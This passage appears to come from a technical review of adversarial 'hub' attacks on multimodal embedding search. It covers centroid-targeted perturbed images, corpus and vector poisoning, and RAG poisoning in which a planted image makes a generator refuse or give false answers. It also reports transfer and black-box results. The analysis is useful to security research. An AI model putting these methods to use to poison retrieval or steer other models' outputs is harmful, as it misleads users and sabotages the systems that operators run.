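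A song counted as a hub if it appeared in more than 25 other songs' recommendation lists, when the average is 5. Of the 15,750 songs, 644 were already hubs, and the attack turned another 6,381 into hubs, mostly with changes that were hard to hear. The new hubs appeared in 48.5 lists on average, about 0.3% of the catalogue, so the attack promoted a large share of songs but each only modestly. Aiming at a random hub or at the strongest one did not help significantly.

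In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Hoedt and colleagues tried to stop hub attacks on a music recommender. Zhang and colleagues object that such attacks require knowing the natural hubs in advance and do not suit modern systems built on neural encoders. Copying a natural hub probably also limits the attack's strength, since the copy will hardly do much better than the original. The two groups' results are not directly comparable, because songs compete with songs in the recommender and there is no modality gap for the attacker to exploit.

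The closest forerunner is Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, which shares several authors with the later work on hubs. They used projected gradient descent to bring the embedding of an image or sound close to that of one chosen input of another kind. In an example from *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), the target is the text "a man in a prison cell". The formula to minimise is

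1 − cos( E(x + δ), T(y) )

where y is the chosen text. Replacing T(y) by the centroid c turns this into the formula for a hub. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also found that they could bring an altered input much closer to its target than real matching pairs are to each other. This is what makes a hub possible, since an image that could get no closer to the centroid than a photograph is to its caption would have an average similarity to the queries of only about 0.311 × 0.454 = 0.14.

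### Why text attacks usually need many passages

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted passages in collections that people search with questions. They too maximised average similarity to a sample of queries. To make several passages, they grouped similar queries and wrote one passage for each group. The table gives the share of unseen questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, for which at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20.

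| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on one data set | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

With 500 passages, the share was at least 50% for every encoder. Contriever was the clear exception, needing only one passage. When Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the original program, a single passage also reached 48.4% against Contriever-MS, and they suspect that the published 0.5% is a misprint. Both models rank by dot product, so a passage can score higher by having a longer embedding as well as a better direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif found such models more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. They also found that encoders whose embeddings cluster in one part of the space tend to be more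 vulnerable, as the role of ρ in the sample-size calculation suggests.

Text is harder to attack partly because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. A pixel value can change that little, but replacing a word is a much larger change, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of its effect. Zhong and colleagues therefore chose one position in the passage at a time, used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and ran the candidates through the encoder to find the best. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas report settings of 100 candidates per step and up to 5,000 steps, so a passage of 50 tokens can take 500,000 trial runs. The image attack takes 1,000 steps, each changing all the pixel values at once.

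Text adds a further complication because the attacker has to plant readable characters rather than tokens. When the system converts those characters back into tokens, they may differ from the ones the attacker optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason the earlier method sometimes did worse than repeating the target query in the passage. With the GTR-T5 encoder, the earlier method reached the top 10 for 27% of single known queries, compared with 57% for repetition. Their method, GASLITE, discards token sequences that change when converted to text and back. It also replaces several tokens per step and averages the gradient over many slightly different texts.

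When GASLITE optimised a passage for a single query, the passage ranked first for that query in every test, on all nine encoders. For a broad mix of unseen queries, however, a single passage never reached the top 10, and with most encoders at least one of 100 passages reached it for only 5–20% of queries. The difficulty of optimising words cannot fully explain these weaker results, because a text can get very close to a chosen target. For queries on one subject, GASLITE also achieved most of the success that hypothetical passages would have if their embeddings lay exactly on the centroids.

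Competition probably explains the rest. In text search, a planted passage competes with other texts, which the modality gap does not disadvantage as it does ordinary images. Li and colleagues inserted vectors directly into text databases, so they did not need to find words that would produce them. The planted vectors made up 1% of the database. They appeared in about 30% of top-10 results when all were placed around one overall centroid, and in about 80% when they were spread over the centroids of many clusters. A single centroid is therefore a weaker target among texts than among images, even for an attacker who can place vectors there exactly.

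Images may also look easier to attack than they are because the hub image was tested on a much smaller collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages had to outrank 8.8 million others, and Zhong and colleagues' passages had to outrank 2.7 million on Natural Questions, but the hub image had to outrank only 5,000 images. A larger gallery would contain more images that closely match a given caption, so a single hub should rank first less often.

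## What a universal hub does to search results

Zhang and colleagues tested universal hubs in three kinds of search: text to image, text to sound and image to image. They first recorded how often the correct item came up in the untouched gallery. They then took 100 separately made hubs and added each one alone to the gallery, ran every test query again, and noted where the hub and the correct item ranked.

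### Text-to-image search

The table gives the averages for COCO, with its 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and ViT and RN50 are two designs of its image encoder.

| Encoder | Hub first | Hub in top 10 | Correct image first, before → after | Correct image in top 10, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% → 10.9% | 81.0% → 79.8% |
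| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% → 11.3% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% → 1.4% | 64.1% → 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.3% |

On ImageBind, the adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

Two of the four rows are not independent tests, because ImageBind keeps the core of OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder. This is probably why their figures are almost identical. With RN50, hubs came first almost every time. With AudioCLIP, the average was 62.0% but the standard deviation was 18.7 points, so some hubs did much worse than others. Zhang and colleagues call AudioCLIP more robust but too inaccurate to be usable. Its inaccuracy doesn't explain the robustness, since RN50 is also much less accurate than ImageBind and is the most vulnerable of the four.

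Adding the hub does not change the order of the other 5,000 images, so the correct image loses first place only if the hub outscores it. With ImageBind, the share of captions whose correct image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, so the hub displaced the correct image for 37.5% of captions. It displaced a wrong image for another 47.6%. The hub therefore ranked first in 77% of the searches that had previously succeeded and 92% of those that had failed. It does somewhat worse when the gallery contains a clear match for the caption.

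### Sound search and search by image

For text-to-sound search, Zhang and colleagues used AudioCaps, a set of 816 sound clips with captions. For image-to-image search, they used bird photographs, with one photograph of each of 200 species in the gallery and 5,724 others as queries. A result was correct if it showed the same species as the query.

| Search | Encoder | Hub first | Hub in top 10 | Correct item first, before → after |
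|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to sound | ImageBind | 52.2% | 81.3% | 10.6% → 7.3% |
| Text to sound | AudioCLIP | 58.0% | 85.8% | 6.2% → 2.5% |
| Image to image | ImageBind | 5.5% | 87.7% | 59.2% → 55.7% |
| Image to image | AudioCLIP | 13.3% | 66.7% | 12.1% → 11.0% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP-ViT | 4.1% | 90.7% | 59.5% → 56.6% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP-RN50 | 20.0% | 77.7% | 22.0% → 20.5% |

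An audio hub ranks first for more than half of all captions, but it displaces few correct results because the encoders rarely ranked the right clip first without it. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 52.2% of all captions but displaced a correct first result for only 3.3% of all captions.

In image-to-image search, the hub is seldom first but usually in the top ten. When the queries are also images, the modality gap no longer lowers the other images' similarity to the query. The high top-ten figures are also partly due to the small gallery. In a gallery of 200 photographs, the average photograph is in the top ten for 5% of queries, compared with 0.2% in a gallery of 5,000. The 90.7% for OpenCLIP-ViT is still about 18 times the average, but it is less impressive than the 98.9% on COCO.

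The adversarial hub's lead over natural hubs also shrinks. With OpenCLIP-ViT, it came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues point out that this ratio understates the difference in harm. A natural hub in this gallery is the right answer for about 28 queries, while an adversarial hub is irrelevant to nearly all the queries that return it.

### One image takes one place

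On COCO, ImageBind's hub is in the top ten for 99.0% of captions, but the correct image's R@10 falls by only 1.2 percentage points. A hub ranked above the correct image pushes it down by exactly one position, so the correct image drops out of the top ten only if it was tenth before. This was the case for about 300 of the 25,000 captions that the hub affected.

By the same reasoning, an attacker who adds m hubs can move an image down by at most m positions, so R@10 cannot fall below the R@(10 − m) measured before the attack. At worst, five hubs would lower ImageBind's R@10 from 81.0% to 72.7%, nine would lower it to 48.4%, and ten would fill the whole top ten.

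Ten hubs might be enough to fill the results list for most captions. Hubs aimed at the same centroid should have similar scores, so when one ranks first, the others should rank just below it. This is a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues did not test several hubs together.

The harm one hub does therefore depends on how many results the system uses. A program that takes only the first image will fail on most searches. If a person looks through a page of ten, the correct image is nearly always still there, one place lower, so a single hub is a poor way to deny service. It still works for advertising, since the advertisement appears on almost every page of results.

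### When a model reads the results

Programs often use fewer results than people do. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the top few search results and bases its answer on them. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system of this kind that answers written questions using captioned pictures. CLIP ranks the pictures, a second model (the reranker) can re-sort the top five, and a third (the generator) writes the answer. For each question, the generator reads one captioned picture on the MultimodalQA benchmark and two on WebQA.

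The global attack plants material designed to be retrieved for every question. It starts with an image of random noise and moves the image's embedding towards the centroid of the question embeddings. One version needs access only to CLIP and plants five entries, with a caption that tells the reranker to accept them. The other plants a single entry but needs access to CLIP, the reranker and the generator, because it also optimises the image to make the reranker accept it and the generator reply "sorry". The table gives the results without reranking and with LLaVA as the generator.

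| Attack | MultimodalQA: correct picture retrieved | MultimodalQA: correct answers | WebQA: correct pictures retrieved | WebQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| Five entries | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| One entry | 5.6% | 9.6% | 44.9% | 0.4% |

In the retrieval tests, a single adversarial image displaces nearly all the correct images when the generator reads one result, but not when it reads two, because one image can fill only one slot. Five adversarial images fill both slots.

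On WebQA, the single adversarial entry left many of the correct pictures in the results, yet the generator answered almost nothing correctly. Five entries removed every correct picture, but 13.4% of the answers were still right. An image that makes the generator apologise therefore does more harm than the loss of all the useful pictures, and in such a system an attacker who can control the answer with one result doesn't need to fill the list.

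Ha and colleagues report that one planted entry reduced accuracy to 0% in one setting, WebQA with Qwen-VL-Chat as both reranker and generator. The one-entry attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing the models. When LLaVA was the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat the generator, it lowered accuracy on MultimodalQA only from 49.6% to 47.2%, while the five-entry attack lowered it to 8.8%.

Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. Ha and colleagues optimised the image on the same questions they tested it on, so the results do not show how well it would work on unseen ones. They kept only questions that both LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat had answered wrongly without retrieval, so the answers depended unusually heavily on the search. The collections held only the pictures for the benchmark questions, at most a few hundred for MultimodalQA and a few thousand for WebQA. Both generators are now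 old, and a current model might ignore a picture of noise.

### Planting one item per question

Most attacks on such systems target chosen questions and plant separate material for each. Ha and colleagues also tried this, with one false picture and caption per question. With access to CLIP, they got the planted picture retrieved for 88.8% of the MultimodalQA questions, and LLaVA gave the false answer they wanted for 56.8%.

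Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, attacked a much larger collection of 481,782 image–text pairs. They chose 50 questions, each consisting of a photograph and a sentence, and planted five pairs for each question. The simplest version copies the question's photograph and adds a text that starts with the question's words and then supports the false answer. The search always returned the planted pairs, and eight models gave the false answer in 98% of cases on average. A less conspicuous version uses a picture that fits the false text, altered so that the pair's embedding is close to the question's. It succeeded in 90% of cases.

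An attacker who plants five pairs per question would need 125,000 pairs to cover the 25,000 COCO captions. A universal hub reaches most of those captions with one image, but it presents the same content everywhere, so the attacker can no longer choose a different lie for each question.

Collection size also matters less to an attacker with one target. An item made for a single query can match it almost perfectly, so half a million competing items make little difference. A universal hub has to be moderately close to all queries. With ImageBind, its average cosine similarity to the captions was 0.392, which an ordinary image could exceed if it fitted a caption unusually well.

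### Larger galleries

A larger gallery contains more images that fit each caption. If it held 100 per caption, and their scores had ImageBind's average of 0.311 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would score about 0.41 on average and the tenth best about 0.36. A hub at 0.39 would lose first place for many captions but would usually stay in the top ten. The numbers 100 and 0.04 are invented, so the example shows only that a hub would probably lose first place before it dropped out of the top ten. Zhang and colleagues tested no gallery of more than 5,000 images, and how quickly a hub weakens in larger ones is unknown.

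The best evidence on large collections comes from text. Li and colleagues planted vectors around one global centre in databases of millions of documents. These vectors made up 1% of the total and took about 30% of the places in the top ten. Since they lie almost at the same point, they probably filled the whole top ten for some queries and were absent for most others.

Spreading the same number of vectors over the centres of more than 3,000 clusters worked better. Across three text encoders and four search methods, the planted vectors took 65–81% of the places on HotpotQA, 46–59% on Natural Questions and 30–58% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. The paper's summary figure of roughly 80% thus describes only the most favourable cases. Large databases usually rely on approximate search, which is faster because it skips most comparisons, but this gave no protection. On HotpotQA with the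 encoder Contriever, the planted vectors took 77% of the places under exact search and 75–81% under the three approximate methods.

Li and colleagues then tried the attack on a collection of 138 million documents, where vectors planted at the cluster centres took 64% of the places, compared with 55% for the same encoder on the 9 million passages of MS MARCO. At least one planted vector was in the top ten for 76% of queries. If the share of planted vectors was again 1%, the attacker added about 1.4 million. The test therefore shows that an attack of this kind can work at a very large scale, but not that a single hub would.

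Two of their other results suggest that competition does weaken a hub. When they sorted queries by similarity to the ten nearest genuine documents, the planted vectors took fewer places for queries with closer documents. They also enlarged the databases by half after the attack, adding documents from other collections but no more planted vectors. The planted vectors' share barely changed on MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA it was 33%, compared with 77% in the main test.

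The number of planted vectors also matters. The table shows the share of places in the search results they took at two planting rates, with Contriever and exact search.

| Collection | 0.1% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 17.2% | 52.9% |
| MS MARCO | 15.2% | 54.9% |

Planting ten times as many vectors captured two to four times as many places in the search results. Even the lower rate requires planting roughly 9,000 vectors in MS MARCO, so these attacks all use far more than one item.

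The planted vectors also made answers worse, though less than their share of the results might suggest. Li and colleagues attacked LongRAG, a question-answering system that feeds retrieved documents to a language model. They measured answer quality by F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on a second benchmark and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a third. Unlike Ha and colleagues with their single planted image, Li and colleagues did not optimise their vectors to control the language model, which could still use any genuine documents that remained.

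Planting a vector also requires more access than planting an image. Li and colleagues could attach any text to their vectors, but a real attacker would need write access to the database, or would have to slip the vectors into a public set of ready-made embeddings that others download. An image hub only has to be uploaded, though its embedding does not reach the centre. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding all the documents with a new model removes the planted vectors. An uploaded image would be re-embedded too, and might remain a hub if the two encoders are similar.

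The results for text embeddings may not apply to every kind of vector. On three older data sets with 96 to 128 dimensions, the same attack took only 11–26% of the places in the search results. CLIP-type embeddings are closer to the text embeddings in size, with several hundred dimensions, but in text-to-image search the modality gap also affects which images rank highest.

### Newer encoders

The encoders in the main experiment are several years old. A literature search found no measurement of how many searches a universal hub image captures on an image-text encoder released in 2025 or 2026. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes hubs built with CLIP and Qwen3 embeddings, but its experiments measure how well a scanner finds them. Deguchi and colleagues found a hub text for SigLIP 2, an encoder from 2025, which shows that a newer model can have the same weakness. However, that hub was a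 text among captions, and it displaced far fewer correct results than the hub images did on COCO.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *One Pic is All it Takes*. They attacked systems that store each document page as a picture, find the page that fits a question and pass it to a model that writes the answer. They planted one image designed to be retrieved for every question and to make the model give a useless reply. The collections held 1,000 and 1,538 pages.

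The planted image always ranked first with a large version of CLIP. It never ranked first with ColPali-v1.3 or GME-Qwen2-VL-2B, two newer encoders designed or trained for document pages, though it sometimes reached the top five. This may be because ColPali represents a page by many vectors instead of one and scores a query by matching each part to the vector that fits it best, so an attacker has no single centroid to target. That can't explain the result for GME, which, like CLIP, compares single embeddings by cosine similarity.

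The attack was weaker than the one on COCO in some respects. Shereen and colleagues allowed a change of only 8/255 per pixel value and ran 250 steps instead of 1,000, and the image had to influence the answer as well as the search. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, even ImageBind's hubs came first for only 62.8% of captions. Shereen and colleagues also tested on only a fifth of the questions, about 20 in one collection and 10 in the other. The result gives reason to doubt that figures like 85% hold for every newer encoder, but a stronger attack might still succeed against these two.

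## Hubs aimed at a single subject

An attacker creates a hub aimed at one subject with the same procedure as a universal hub, but samples only queries on that subject. The formula does not keep the image away from other queries, so how often the hub appears in unrelated searches depends on how close the subject's centroid is to the rest of the queries.

### Subjects defined by a word or by a cluster

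Zhang and colleagues tested two definitions of a subject on COCO with ImageBind. For the first, they had ChatGPT pick 100 distinctive words for visual concepts from the captions, leaving out function words such as "of" and non-visual words such as "play". The queries on a subject were all the captions that contained its word.

The second definition uses k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into groups of near neighbours. It divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters averaging 25 captions each. Captions in the same cluster don't have to share any words. For example, "mountain climbing" and "camping under the stars" could both belong to a cluster about outdoor adventures.

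| Hub | Tested on | Hub first | Hub in top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Captions with the word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 50.8 |
| Word-based | Unrelated captions | 0.2% | 0.7% | 912.1 |
| Cluster-based | Captions in the cluster | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated captions | 8.6% | 18.4% | 24.1 |
| Universal | All captions | 85.1% | 99.0% | 1 |

The cluster-based hubs were retrieved for 100% of the intended captions, but the attacker seems to have used these same captions to make the hubs. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the hubs would work on new searches on the subject.

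An earlier version of the paper did test new searches. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for Amazon, LeBron James, Spotify, the Olympics and Marilyn Monroe, and held back ten queries on each subject. The hubs ranked first for every held-back query. However, the gallery came from COCO, which consists of everyday scenes, so it probably contained few pictures that matched these queries well.

### Why clusters work better than words

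K-means forms groups that suit this attack because it is designed to minimize the average squared distance between the vectors and their group's centroid. For vectors of length one, this average within a group is 1 − |m|², where m is the group's centroid. The highest average similarity that any image can have with the group is |m|, so this maximum is higher for tighter groups.

Captions that share a word are not necessarily similar. "A hot dog with mustard on a paper plate" and "a dog asleep on a sofa" both contain the word "dog", but the first resembles captions about burgers, while the second resembles captions about pets and living rooms. The centroid of all captions containing "dog" lies between these groups and is not very close to either.

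A rough estimate shows how much a tight group helps. Suppose the 25 captions in a cluster have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another (an invented figure; for random captions it is 0.219). Their centroid then has a length of about 0.72, which is the highest average similarity an image can have to them. If the hub reaches 86% of this maximum, as the universal hub does for its own captions, its average similarity to the cluster is 0.62. This is twice the average of 0.311 between a caption and its own image, so hardly any gallery image could outrank the hub.

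Hubs made for a particular word ranked first for only 28.6% of the captions containing it, while the universal hub ranked first for 85.1% of all captions. The geometry does not explain this gap. Captions that share a word should be at least as alike as random captions, so a hub aimed at them should do at least as well as a universal hub. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack is more effective when the queries share a meaning, which is probably true, but the word-based hubs must have had some other weakness. The search may have left these images further from their centroids, though it is unclear why it would.

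The centroid of a tight group also remains a hub as a collection grows. Li and colleagues found this for text embeddings and confirmed it by simulating a collection that grew only by adding new groups of 100 vectors. A real photo gallery is less favourable to the attacker because it usually gains pictures of existing subjects as well as new ones.

### How conspicuous a targeted hub is

Zhang and colleagues describe concept-specific hubs as the stealthier attack, and a simple calculation seems to support this. A hub that came first for all 25 captions of an average cluster, and never appeared for any other caption, would come first for 25 / 25,000 = 0.1% of all queries. The strongest natural hub comes first for 102 captions, or 0.41%, about four times as many.

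The imaginary hub would be even harder to notice in the top ten. The average photograph appears there for 50 captions, so a hub that appeared for only 25 would be below average. Counting appearances across all searches could not single it out, so defences based on such counts have more trouble with targeted hubs than with universal ones.

The cluster-based hubs in the experiment were much more conspicuous than this. The average hub came first for 8.6% of unrelated captions, or about 2,150, which is 86 for every caption it was meant for. Including the 25 intended captions, it came first about 2,170 times, 21 times as often as the strongest natural hub. It was in the top ten for about 4,600 captions, 92 times as many as the average photograph.

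These hubs are stealthy only compared with a universal hub, which is the top result about ten times as often. Users would probably notice them too, since a cluster-based hub is the top result in about one unrelated search in twelve. The paper understates this by calling it "a modest trade-off between effectiveness and stealthiness".

Word-based hubs were better hidden. They came first for about 50 unrelated captions, half the strongest natural hub's 102. Their total also depends on how common the word is, because they come first for some of the captions that contain it. At a success rate of 28.6%, a hub would pass 102 if its word occurred in more than about 180 captions.

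### Where the unwanted results come from

Part of the spill-over comes from how "unrelated" is defined. A thousand clusters divide everyday photographs very finely, so a popular subject such as surfing probably fills several of them. A search for a surfer then counts as unrelated if its caption falls into the cluster next to the target.

Li and colleagues measured how much such clusters overlap in three collections of text, which they had divided into thousands of clusters. They used the silhouette score, which compares a vector's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. The score is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for heavily overlapping ones, and it averaged about 0.06 in all three collections. Vectors from other clusters that lie in the same region are also close to the same centroid. Captions may well behave in the same way.

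Neighbouring clusters can't explain everything, however. The median rank of 24.1 means that a typical cluster-based hub ranks in roughly the top 24 of 5,001 images for about half of all captions, and no single subject accounts for that many captions.

The rest comes from the direction that all captions share. Captions in a cluster have an average cosine of about 0.219 with all captions. If the cluster's centroid has a length of 0.72, as in the estimate above, a vector pointing at it has an average similarity of 0.219 / 0.72 = 0.30 to all captions. An image that gets 86% of the way has about 0.26. An ordinary image has 0.014, and the correct image for a caption has a similarity of 0.311 to that caption. The hub therefore usually ranks behind the best matches but ahead of nearly all other images, which fits the measured ranks. The hub aimed at the medoid, a single central caption, had a similar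 median rank of 44.

By this reasoning, word-based hubs should spill over more than cluster-based ones. A looser group has a shorter centroid, so dividing 0.219 by its length gives a higher average similarity to captions in general. But the word-based hubs' median rank for unrelated captions was 912, which again suggests that these images never got close to their targets. If so, their low spill-over reflects weakness and is poor evidence that a hub can be both strong and well aimed.

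The five named subjects provide better evidence for that. Their hubs ranked first for every held-back query but for only 3.1% of the ordinary COCO captions on average. The Marilyn Monroe hubs ranked first for 0.3%, or about 75 captions, fewer than the strongest natural hub did. The hubs were in the top ten for 12.8% of ordinary captions on average, but the figure was 44.3% for one of the five subjects.

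The low figures are probably due in part to the choice of subjects. Names of celebrities and companies are unlike typical COCO captions, so their centroids should have less in common with those captions. On a site where people often search for film stars, a Marilyn Monroe hub might also come up in searches for other actresses, and testing with COCO captions is unlikely to show this.

### Penalising similarity to other subjects

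An attacker can also reduce the spill-over directly. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* does this when it makes targeted hubs to test its scanner. Its formula includes the usual reward for similarity to queries on the chosen subject, but subtracts a penalty for similarity to queries on other subjects. This steers the search away from the direction that all queries share and toward what is specific to the subject.

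The simplest such penalty is the hub's average similarity to the outside queries. The best direction is then the subject's centroid minus the centroid of the other queries. With the same invented cluster and ImageBind's figures, adding the penalty lowers the ideal vector's average similarity to the intended captions from 0.72 to about 0.55. Its average similarity to the other captions falls from 0.30 to about zero, roughly that of an ordinary image. An image that reached only 86% of the 0.55 would still have a similarity of 0.47 to its intended captions, well above the 0.311 of a correct image. The attacker could remove most of the general spill-over and still have a strong hub, though searches on closely related subjects would remain a problem.

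This estimate assumes that the attacker can reach the new direction by changing pixels. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* does not test that, because it optimises the embeddings directly, without producing an image. Zhang and colleagues used no penalty for the hubs in the table, and they expect later methods to combine success and stealth better.

### Between a broad and a targeted attack

How often a hub appears depends on its subject's share of searches as well as on the attacker's aim. A hub that comes first for every query on its subject, and for no others, overtakes the strongest natural hub once the subject accounts for more than 0.41% of searches. On COCO that is 102 captions, or about four average clusters. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* instead divides COCO into 40 domains, which would average 625 captions each. A hub that came first for every caption in an average domain would do so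 about six times as often as the strongest natural hub. Real traffic is also uneven, and in a shoe shop a hub aimed at shoes would appear for nearly every search.

Looking at which searches return the item is a better way to tell the two kinds of attack apart. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* sorts queries into clusters and records what share of an item's appearances comes from each. It then calculates the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and scales it from 0 (all from one cluster) to 1 (equally from all clusters). Its universal hubs scored 0.92, and its targeted hubs, made with the penalty, scored 0.06.

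On this scale, the cluster-based hubs of Zhang and colleagues would be nearer to a weak universal attack than to a targeted one, although the attacker chose the sample from a single subject. With 25 captions per cluster, the 2,170 captions for which an image ranks first must come from at least 87 of the 1,000 clusters. The image's score would be at least log 87 / log 1,000, or about 0.65, and higher if the captions were spread over more clusters. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different clusters and the scanner counts more than first places.

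## What the attacker has to know

The attacker whose hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions had a copy of the encoder and 100 captions like those users would type. A real attacker may lack either. Lacking the encoder is usually the bigger handicap, although Zhang and colleagues removed only one kind of knowledge at a time in their tests on COCO.

They consider full knowledge of the encoder realistic because many systems use public models, and attackers can sometimes copy or steal a private one. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. The principle is a good reason for a defender to plan for the worst case, but it isn't evidence of how often attackers have the encoder.

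### Hubs made on other encoders

An attacker without the encoder can make a hub on public encoders and hope that it also works on the target. This is a transfer attack. The attacker embeds the same sample of captions with each of K public encoders, which gives a centroid for each, and looks for the pixel changes that maximise

(1/K) × [ cos( E_1(x + δ), c_1 ) + … + cos( E_K(x + δ), c_K ) ]

The encoders can have quite different embedding spaces because the formula compares each image embedding only with the centroid from the same encoder. Zhang and colleagues used each of their four encoders in turn as the target and made the hubs with the other three.

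| Target encoder | Hub first | Hub in top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 764 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 597 |

The two successes are close to full-knowledge attacks. *ImageBind* (2023) explains that its developers kept OpenCLIP's image and text encoders fixed while they added the other kinds of input, so an attacker who had one of the two models in effect had the other's image encoder. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues made hubs on OpenCLIP-ViT alone, and these ranked first for 87.8% of captions on ImageBind, compared with 87.7% for hubs made on ImageBind itself. The three-encoder hubs probably did worse because they had to suit two other encoders within the same pixel budget.

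The two failures are the real tests of transfer between encoders. The hubs ranked first for about 25 captions on RN50 and 50 on AudioCLIP, compared with 5 for an average image. The hubs therefore had some effect, but no more than a natural hub might have.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how similar the architectures are, but the AudioCLIP result suggests that similar architecture is not enough. The attack on AudioCLIP failed even though AudioCLIP is a further-trained CLIP model with the RN50 design and the attacker's three encoders included an RN50. ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT share trained weights as well as a design.

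*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya et al., 2026) found a similar limit with nearly blank images containing a few coloured dots that make an encoder match the image to one chosen description. Images made using a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP matched the intended description better than 999 others about 94% of the time. On ViT-B/32, a similar model that divides the picture into larger patches, they did so only 1.1% of the time.

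Shereen and colleagues also found no transfer in their attack on document search. An image made without the target encoder never reached the top five, even for the single question it was aimed at. But an attacker targeting only one question may not need an encoder. When the researchers asked the image generator Gemini-2.5-Flash for a suitable picture, the result always came first with two of the three encoders. This doesn't extend to hubs, since generated pictures aimed at five related questions came first only 1% of the time.

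Other attacks have transferred between models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images made on several public CLIP models that misled closed commercial models, and reports that even a screenshot of one could manipulate reverse image search. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack that succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14 succeeded 52% of the time on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper treats these rounded figures as preliminary. Neither attack had to make one image outrank a gallery for thousands of captions, so they don't show that hubs would transfer, but they suggest that a stronger attempt is worth making. Two of the three encoders that Zhang and colleagues used against RN50 were practically the same, so the hubs were optimized on a narrow set of models.

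### Searching by similarity scores

Some encoders are available only as online services, so an attacker can use them but can't obtain a copy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google's Vertex AI embeddings, which the furniture retailer Wayfair uses. The attacker can find the cosine between any image and the centroid, but not the gradient that shows how to change the image to increase it.

Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, an existing method for this situation. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels within the budget, obtains the new score, and keeps the change only if the score has risen. With up to 100,000 calls per hub, the hubs ranked first for 0.7% of captions on both ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, 4.6% on AudioCLIP and 5.0% on RN50. They ranked in the top ten for 15–16% of captions on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, and for about 23% on AudioCLIP and RN50.

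This is far below what the same attacker achieves with gradients, because each random trial gives only one score. But 0.7% is about 175 captions, more than the 102 for which ImageBind's strongest natural hub comes first. The hubs also varied widely. On ImageBind, the top-ten figure averaged 15.2% with a standard deviation of 16.1 points, so an attacker could make several hubs and upload the best.

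Random search does much better when the task is easier. Gupta and colleagues also kept random changes that raised a score, and reached their 94% with 50,000 calls per image. Their task was easier because each image had a single target and they could change a pixel value by any amount. They also started from a white canvas, and the method almost stopped working when they started from random noise. The detail in an ordinary photograph may hinder the search too.

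An attacker can also reach a broader target if the image can look like anything. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made images that matched the titles of ten famous paintings at once. One of their methods used only similarity scores. It searched the 7,056-number codes that part of an image generator turns into pictures, a much smaller space than all pixel values. An evolutionary algorithm tried about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or about 560,000 in total.

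The resulting image had a cosine of 0.32 to 0.38 with every title, at least as high as the matching painting's. An image made with gradients and no pixel limit reached about 0.54. The test used only ten titles, compared with 25,000 captions, but it suggests that score-guided search is more useful for making meaningless hubs than for advertisements that have to stay recognisable.

### The test on Pinecone's example application

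Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image-to-image search application from the vector database company Pinecone. The attacker could upload images but could not see or change the system's settings, and used OpenCLIP-ViT to make the hubs. The gallery and queries were the bird photographs from the earlier image-to-image tests.

The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and was in the top five for 31.7%. In a gallery of 200, the average image comes first for 0.5% and is in the top five for 2.5%, so the hub appeared 13 to 15 times as often. The share of queries with the right species in first place fell only slightly, from 25.4% to 24.5%.

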